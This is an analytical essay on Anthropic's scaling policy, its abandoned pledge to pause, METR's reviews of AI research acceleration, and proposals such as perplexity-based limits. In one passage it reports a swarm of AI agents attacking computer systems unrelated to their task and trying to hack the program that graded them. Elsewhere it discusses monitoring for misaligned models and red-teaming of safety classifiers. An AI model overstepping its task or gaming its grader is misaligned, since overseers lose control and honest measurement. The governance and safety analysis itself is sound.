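| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
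|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | September 2023 | Safety levels and the pledge to pause |
| **2.0** | October 2024 | Broader exception; six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| **2.1** | March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating junior AI research and for dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| **2.2** | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| **3.0** | February 2026 | No pledge to pause; Risk Reports and a Roadmap instead |
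| **3.1** | April 2, 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| **3.2** | April 29, 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for outside reviews |
| **3.3** | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

### The forecasts behind the pledge

When it replaced the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had originally expected tests to show when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic would then add the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. It knew that it probably couldn't achieve some of the later safeguards alone, but it hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

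The test results were much less clear than Anthropic had expected, especially in biology. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions about viruses well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but those results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

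The new laws on safety frameworks owe a good deal to Anthropic's example, but Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says that no legislature has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Anthropic blames a political climate that favors growth and competitiveness. Its own uncertainty also hurt its case, because it couldn't say whether its model was dangerous and so was badly placed to ask for an emergency law.

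Anthropic cited RAND's findings as evidence that the higher safeguards were out of reach. RAND had described five levels of security for AI models and found that the highest, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But according to Williams and Freund, the ASL-4 security standard corresponded to RAND's fourth level, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic's next step was impossible.

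In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds at which they would need protection against states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

But Anthropic had promised to pause in this situation, when its safeguards weren't ready. It had since changed its view of whether pausing alone would do any good. In the terms of the previous section, it had lowered its estimate of *p*, the chance that a pause would be the right choice when the time came. The problem of less careful rivals was not a surprise either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with Karnofsky on the idea of such policies in 2023, and in its first outline it discussed what would happen if cautious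 developers slowed down while others rushed ahead.

### What the pledge achieved

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block any that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something very like the policy. The difficulty was organizational as much as technical. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure the companies hosting Claude followed the same rules. Most of these people had other priorities, and the public commitment gave them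 a common reason to cooperate.

Anthropic also published a report on why it thought its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed changes, someone would often point out that the next edition would have to explain those changes. This worked as a small audience cost inside the company, and it didn't depend on any threat to pause.

He has a stake in the matter, and he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Some other companies have built similar classifiers, so Anthropic might have done so anyway, though perhaps later. The safeguards were also less complete than they seemed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed, and changed its assessment of the risk from known types of weapon as a result.

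Anthropic met its ASL-3 security standard partly by narrowing it. Originally, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating the safeguards, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision. Karnofsky thinks stopping a skilled employee who already has access to a model would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available. He may well be right, but the pledge was meant for cases where a safeguard wasn't ready in time, and Anthropic narrowed the standard instead of delaying the model.

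The policy probably had its largest effect on other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by March 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic's example. They copied the policy's structure more readily than its promise to stop, and legislators then wrote that structure into law.

### Side effects

Karnofsky argues that the pledge also made Anthropic worse at judging risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, which would greatly harm the company and, he thinks, do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models weren't yet that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

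Even an honest company would feel this pressure. Suppose it would lose 100 by failing to declare a model that has crossed a threshold, counting both the harm and the disgrace. If it would lose only 10 by declaring, because it just has to add some classifiers, it should declare whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed. If declaring means a long pause, and a loss of 80, it should declare only when the chance is above 80%. When the tests are ambiguous, the chance will often be between 10% and 80%. So the company has most reason to say it hasn't reached the thresholds that require a pause, which are the ones for the most dangerous models.

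Anthropic's actions in 2025 fit the first half of this example. It could manage the ASL-3 safeguards, and it activated them without being sure that Claude Opus 4 needed them. There is less public evidence for the second half. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that this had become hard to rule out and took more subjective judgment than it would like. However, crossing that threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was handling the risk of misaligned models, and it published a report on much the same subject anyway. Anthropic also stated publicly that its models didn't yet need ASL-4 safeguards, but such statements can't show whether Anthropic was influenced by what it would lose by pausing.

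Karnofsky also worried that people who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose. A mild example came in the first year, when Anthropic, which had promised to test its models every three months, finished one round three days late. It said the extra time had made the tests better, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing them. It had also promised that its tests would have enough safety margin that a model trained with up to six times as much effective compute would not cross a threshold unnoticed. In one area it had not designed the tests to do this, and it admitted that its methods could not support such a prediction with confidence. Evidently nobody knew whether the promise was feasible when Anthropic made it.

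The pledge also influenced Anthropic's priorities. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how much data could leave its network. A model's files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them under such a limit. Karnofsky considers this work a reasonable bet, but he fears it drew attention away from the many small, dull repairs that improve a company's overall security. Anthropic found about 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its training delay in late 2026, which suggests that his concern was justified.

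Preparing for ASL-4 had the opposite problem. The goals were so hard to reach that staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the threshold was still far away. Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometers, which he would do faster if he aimed for a personal record rather than a world record.

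### Version 3.0

Anthropic released the rewritten policy on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. If a model could sabotage the systems it works on in high-stakes settings, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

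The more demanding measures are now recommendations to the industry. They include security good enough to stop states from stealing a model, and a "strong argument" that a model doesn't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Under version 2, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if its competitors didn't match it. Under version 3, as Williams and Freund point out, it starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore no longer has to justify holding itself to the lower standard.

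Two kinds of document replace the old penalties. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals nonbinding and grades itself on them. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are, including important ones it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead with them. If part of the reason is that competitors' models are already about as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

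Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the published report. Karnofsky says that few organizations have the expertise and independence to do these reviews, and that an unfair reviewer could do serious damage because Anthropic couldn't respond publicly without revealing secrets. He would have preferred a somewhat lower threshold for requiring a review.

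### Was the pledge worth keeping?

Karnofsky never saw a voluntary pause as a main purpose of the policy. He wanted it to push the company into building safeguards, give legislators something to copy and help people agree about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". He thinks a rigid commitment helps prevent wrong decisions if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He has a private list of circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but they depend on factors such as the political mood and how persuasive the evidence is, and he doesn't believe anyone could turn them into a rule.

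Anthropic could have kept the pledge and later used its exception. Some people expected this to alarm the public in a useful way. Karnofsky thinks nothing would have happened, except that other developers would have learned they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thinks staff couldn't work toward the Roadmap's achievable goals and the old policy's remote ones at the same time.

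Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of Anthropic within the AI safety community, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He says none of them told him that it depended on what other companies did. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy in 2023, maintains that its text clearly stated when the company would pause. Habryka answers that the text left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think pausing was a good idea. If they didn't, they could rewrite the policy, and he doesn't think such a promise should be called a commitment.

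Karnofsky objects that rewriting the pledge was far from easy. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. So the pledge was a real restraint, though it resembled the delay that Elster lists among the ways of binding oneself more than the ropes that held Ulysses. A year's delay helps against a sudden temptation but not against a settled change of mind.

Other critics say people relied on the pledge, for instance when deciding where to work. Karnofsky suspects this is partly true but says he has seen few specific examples. One critic argued that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up safeguards, it should have said so loudly and campaigned for a pause, since political will depends partly on what leading companies tell the public. Amodei did part of this in September 2026, when he called for the whole industry to slow down. Critics also pointed out that Amodei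 and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stood to become very rich when the company sold shares.

The formula from the previous section helps show what each side would have to believe. With *b* at 0.5, *L* at 100 and *M* at 40, binding was better if the chance that a pause would be right was above 0.44. Suppose a pause by Anthropic alone would prevent only a fifth of the harm, because rivals would soon release similar models. Then *L* is 20 and the break-even chance rises to 0.8. If someone is certain that Anthropic would wrongly carry on if left free, *b* is 1, but the break-even chance is still 0.67. So distrust of Anthropic isn't enough to justify the pledge. A critic also has to think that one company's pause would do a lot of good, most likely by alarming governments or shaming competitors, which Karnofsky denies.

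His complaint about distorted judgment is less convincing as a reason for dropping the pledge. A company that finds it hard to judge its own models honestly could let an outside body decide when they have crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's doubts about reviewers suggest why Anthropic didn't want this, but they also show how much the old policy relied on the company to judge itself.

Williams and Freund were at first rather hostile to the new policy but came to see it more favorably. They think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a believable sign that the company took the risks seriously, and it might have spurred others to act. They don't expect the same of a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead. They also worry that other companies will copy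 the looser promises but not the new reports. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it admit this than leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor. They suggest modest commitments that Anthropic could still have made unconditionally, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability.

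The withdrawal doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the prospectus for the company's share offering, puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. Strong demand for Claude could have hidden some losses, but the people who minded most were specialists who read such policies closely. Anthropic also said it had learned something new, the kind of explanation that made people judge a president less harshly in the survey experiments on audience costs. This didn't satisfy the specialists, because they could check it against what employees had told them earlier.

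### The looser policy in practice

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would work harder toward realistic goals than toward impossible ones. By April 2026 it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional kinds of security and finished a report on how keeping user data differently could improve its safeguards. In October it kept a harder promise, to develop an internal method for bypassing its own biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. The program pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between April and September. It finished almost three months before the target date, though it had only moderate confidence at the start.

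These results support Karnofsky's view that a company can make progress without threatening itself with a pause. But the support is limited, because Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach and judged for itself whether it had.

He also expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome conclusion no longer had drastic consequences. Outside reviewers have tested this expectation twice, both times on the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In February, Anthropic's first Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from such automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published its original review along with an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public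 report.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its best models had begun to reach the maximum scores on the tests it relied on.

The policy's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two. Anthropic reported in August that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have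 exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

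So Anthropic's public statement was defensible but made the threshold seem further away than it was. Since crossing it would no longer force a pause, fear of a pause can't be the main explanation. Companies have other reasons to sound reassuring, and a report can mislead without anyone intending it to. Removing the required pause evidently didn't prevent misleading statements, and it didn't make the tests clear either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around METR's estimate for October as roughly 1.3 to 3, which extends well to either side of two. The argument over 1.97 affected the wording of a report, but it might have decided whether the company had to stop if the old policy had still applied.

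### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic gave METR more access to its internal data than the policy required, and without that access nobody outside the company would have known about the private estimate. But Anthropic kept control over what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might speed up the race that the policy is meant to make safer, but the redactions leave readers with little means of checking METR's conclusion.

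Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also written for METR, but it didn't use the veto and removed nothing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews since April. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought that it should next time. The reviews that took place therefore depended mostly on Anthropic's goodwill. Mowshowitz has also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for METR's full findings, which would take the decision on disclosure away from Anthropic.

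### The November statement

Anthropic changed its position on the research threshold within about two weeks, mostly in the prospectus for its share offering. The first version, filed on October 26, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on November 2, added that this had already happened once and that the company might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from them that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the redacted material.

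On November 10, Anthropic filed another amendment saying that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains why both statements can be true. A single model can meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, and Mythos 5.2 was not close to that. The company as a whole can meet it by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress, as long as AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models.

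Allowing for expectations is a sensible answer to one of the old policy's failures, because by the time the company can prove from test results that progress has doubled, it has already done the research behind it. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

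The statement is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more candid if candor has milder consequences for it. Anthropic announced, before it had proof, that it had met its most important threshold, whereas under the old policy it would have had strong reasons to wait. But it made the announcement five days after METR's report, in a document where misleading investors is illegal, and Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law and an outside evaluator may have done more to prompt the announcement than the revised policy did.

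Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap. The company plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic checks of whether its models are aligned. The stronger measures it recommends to the whole industry remain optional, because it says it cannot commit to them on its own. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

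Under version 2.2, much the same threshold would have required security against state hackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could have provided that in time only by pausing or coming close to it. Anthropic could probably have used the exception instead, since its American rivals were only a few months behind and had no such security either. Mowshowitz had written in October that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, so its later training delay was more than he expected. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and could have chosen not to delay at all.

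## Conditions, escape clauses and shared limits

Anthropic found its pledge to pause too rigid, but it had options besides keeping or dropping the pledge. A pledge can depend on what others do, allow departures with a penalty, expire on a set date or come up for regular review. It can also require its maker only to follow a procedure or report its progress publicly.

| Form | Failure it helps prevent | Failure it invites |
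|---|---|---|
| **Conditional pledge** | A rival takes advantage of the pledge | Everyone waits for everyone else |
| **Escape clause** | A wrong forecast forces the maker to do something harmful | The maker leaves whenever the pledge is inconvenient |
| **Expiry date** | The pledge outlives the facts behind it | Opponents wait for it to run out |
| **Scheduled review** | The terms go out of date | Each review is a chance to weaken them |
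| **Procedural duty** | The maker decides carelessly or in secret | The maker goes through the motions |
| **Graded public goal** | Staff give up on an impossible target | The maker picks easy goals and marks itself generously |

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which governments adopted in 1997, was a conditional pledge. It would take effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialized ones to account for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. A country that ratified early therefore didn't risk having to cut its emissions alone. But after the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol couldn't reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified it only in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

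An expiry date can make a pledge easier to accept, but it also helps those who want to end the pledge. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, so opponents didn't have to win a vote to repeal it.

Reviews can tighten a pledge as well as loosen it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of certain chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and to reassess the rules at least every four years. By 1992 its members had agreed to end almost all production in rich countries by 1996, which was easier because manufacturers were finding substitutes. Anthropic's early revisions to its policy mostly loosened it.

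American environmental law requires federal agencies to study and publish the likely effects of major projects, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that they needn't then choose the least harmful option. Anthropic's Risk Reports work in much the same way.

### Why an exit should cost something

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) sets out a theory of central bank commitments that can be broken for a penalty. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to inflate, as Kydland and Prescott showed. It can hand the job to a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little in a deep recession. Lohmann proposes letting the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty, which should be above zero but low enough that the government would sometimes accept it.

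Suppose the government loses 5 by overruling the banker. In a mild recession it would gain only 2 from lower rates, so it leaves the banker alone. In a deep recession it would gain 20. The banker foresees this and cuts rates until the government would gain no more than 5 by cutting them further. In Lohmann's model the government never has to use its power, but the power still changes what the banker does in an emergency. People know that the banker will hold firm in ordinary times, so they go on expecting low inflation.

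Australia's Reserve Bank Act of 1959, for example, let the government overrule the Reserve Bank, but the Treasurer had to put both sides of the disagreement before Parliament. No government used the power in the next sixty years.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that signs a trade agreement can't know how hard its steelmakers or farmers will later press for protection. Without an escape clause, the government may break the agreement outright when that pressure is strong, and its partners may then abandon it too. With an escape clause, the government accepts a penalty, protects the industry for a while and stays in the agreement.

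Suppose a government gains 5 from protection in an ordinary year and 60 during a surge of imports, and would lose 40 by breaking the agreement. If the penalty for using the escape clause is less than 5, the government will use it every year. If the penalty is more than 40, the government will break the agreement during a surge instead. If the penalty is between 5 and 40, it will use the clause only during a surge.

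For a voluntary pledge, that upper limit may be low. An AI company that finds its escape clause too burdensome can withdraw the whole pledge, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered much for doing so.

The penalty for misusing an escape clause can also come late. In March 2002, President George W. Bush used the WTO's escape clause to put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The clause applies only if a surge of imports is seriously hurting a domestic industry. In November 2003, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the United States hadn't met the conditions. The European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports, and Bush dropped the tariffs in December, after they had protected steelmakers for 21 months.

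### A pause pledge with an exit

The earlier formula for a pledge to pause can include an exit. If there is a 0.3 chance that a pause will be right, a company that makes no pledge has an expected loss of 15, while one that makes a pledge with no exit has an expected loss of 28, because it will probably pause unnecessarily.

Now suppose the company can leave its pledge at a cost of 10, perhaps in delay and bad publicity. When a pause is unnecessary, it pays 10 to leave instead of losing 40 by pausing. When a pause is right, it may still misuse the exit, and it then loses 100 in all. If it does this in a tenth of those cases, its expected loss is

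0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 10

which is better than either binding itself rigidly or staying free. If it misuses the exit in four tenths of those cases, its expected loss is 19, and it would have done better to make no pledge. The break-even rate of misuse is about 27%. Without a pledge, the company would wrongly carry on half the time, so the pledge has to cut that figure nearly in half to be worth making.

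Misuse of the exit matters more when a pause is more likely to be right. If that chance is 0.6, the rigid pledge has an expected loss of 16, and a pledge with an exit does better only if the company misuses the exit less than a fifth of the time.

Raising the price should reduce misuse. Suppose that in the cases where the company is tempted, its gain from wrongly carrying on is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.5. It will then misuse the exit only if it stands to gain more than the price. With the chance at 0.3 again, the results are:

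| Price of the exit | Needed pauses that the company skips | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as no pledge) | 50% | 15 |
| 5 | 30% | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 12.5 | 0% | 8.75 |
| 20 | 0% | 14 |
| 40 (same as a rigid pledge) | 0% | 28 |

The best penalty for leaving a commitment is a moderate one, as in Lohmann's model. A penalty is useful when outsiders can't check the company's reasons, because a company with a good reason to leave will accept the penalty and one with a weak reason won't.

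This works only if good reasons are worth more to the company than bad ones, which may not be true in a race. Suppose the company could gain anything from 0 to 60 by wrongly carrying on, because it might win the whole market. Every price then gives a higher expected loss than making no pledge. A price high enough to deter most misuse would also keep the company from leaving when it should, so somebody has to examine the reasons themselves.

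### Who decides whether the exit applies

The company knows the most about its own models, but it is also the party the pledge is supposed to restrain. An outside judge can be wrong too. If a cautious judge cuts misuse to 5% but refuses three in ten legitimate requests to leave the pledge, the company's expected loss is 14.8, which is hardly better than having no pledge. Karnofsky's worry about unfair reviewers is reasonable on these numbers, although a judge who refused only one in ten would reduce the loss to 10.6.

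The industry's closest equivalent to an outside judge is a new kind of evaluator who works inside the company. In his September essay, Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. He wanted them to check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He did not list deciding whether a company may depart from a pledge among their duties.

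On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Two press reports emphasized different aspects of METR's freedom to publish, and both were right. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. In November, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers had to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic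 had removed.

Some critics don't think METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to those they evaluate, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for company auditors.

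Gyges wrote in September, before METR said that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. An evaluator that will publish such a finding is some check on the company. But the point about authority still stands, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors the way an AI company can dismiss an outside evaluator.

Money is another problem. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

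Evaluators could still make it harder for a company to abandon a pledge, even without having the final word. The company might promise not to invoke an escape clause until its evaluators have said publicly whether they agree that it applies. It could then overrule them, but only publicly, like the Australian Treasurer.

### What Amodei proposed and what the companies signed

In September, Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm that they had. He did not call for a halt to training. Everything he proposed except the outside evaluators depended on agreement, first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

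Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the formula, he had raised his estimate of the chance that slowing down would be right.

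Altman and Elon Musk were among those who quickly welcomed the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was less happy about companies setting their own pace. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares. A leader has an interest in an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions, even if it sincerely believes the agreement would make the world safer.

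Two weeks later, on September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't limit speed, and it creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

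The accord imposes only procedural duties, so a company can meet all of them and still develop AI as fast as it likes. Its main value may be that it commits companies to giving outsiders access, because any later agreement to slow down would need people who can check whether its members are complying.

Amodei's second essay, in November, moved from agreements between companies to legislation. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The laws would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and include measures to pace the most advanced models more generally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. This partly answers Sacks's complaint about liability.

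The essay also contains a conditional pledge. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but he says that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The pledge specifies no test, date or outside judge. It is open to Habryka's objection to the old policy, since it depends entirely on what the company's leaders think at the time.

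### Common limits tied to perplexity

The most specific proposal for a shared limit came from OpenAI's chief scientist on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of successive OpenAI models. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors judge OpenAI's progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Perplexity is pretraining loss on a different scale. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2. The model's predictions of the next piece of text are then, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options.

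David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki proposes this because he expects further transformative abilities once models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be, and he expects the main ways of checking models to become less reliable.

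The milestone is in effect an escape clause that requires meeting a condition instead of accepting a penalty. In a reply to Manheim, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even when it is. If he is right, an honest judge would have to refuse nearly every request to resume. Using the earlier numbers, if the judge refused nine in ten legitimate requests, the company's expected loss would be about 26 even if it never misused the escape clause, almost as much as under a rigid pledge. Companies would then be under heavy pressure to settle for an easier milestone, as Anthropic was with its security standard.

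OpenAI has not promised to stop at 0.7 or any other figure. Several of its employees said soon after the post appeared that it wasn't a specific proposal.

### Can one number apply to every company?

Manheim's main objection is that the companies' figures aren't comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and loss is an average per token. Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict.

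Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 975. The first divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, so its average loss per token is 0.75. The second divides it into 1,950, so its average is 0.5. A limit of 0.6 would stop only the second model, even though both predict equally well. Manheim says that a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models significantly closer to any fixed limit.

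Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, and OpenAI employees said the adjustment wasn't hard. Manheim accepts that, but thinks a company making a good-faith offer shouldn't leave it to others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

The companies also test their models on different text. Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights. For a common limit, someone would therefore have to run every company's models on the same text and keep that text secret so that nobody could train on it. Evaluators inside the companies might be able to do this.

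Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that comparisons between companies can wait, because changes in each company's own models matter most at first. A limit based on those changes could, for example, cap how much each company reduces its loss per year. But a company that is behind could then never catch up by improving its pretraining faster, so it would have little reason to sign.

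### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures, but he listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that uses scored practice tasks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

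OpenAI's own data support him. As Mowshowitz points out, they show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go well below GPT-4's loss, they could have kept the agreement and still built GPT-5.2.

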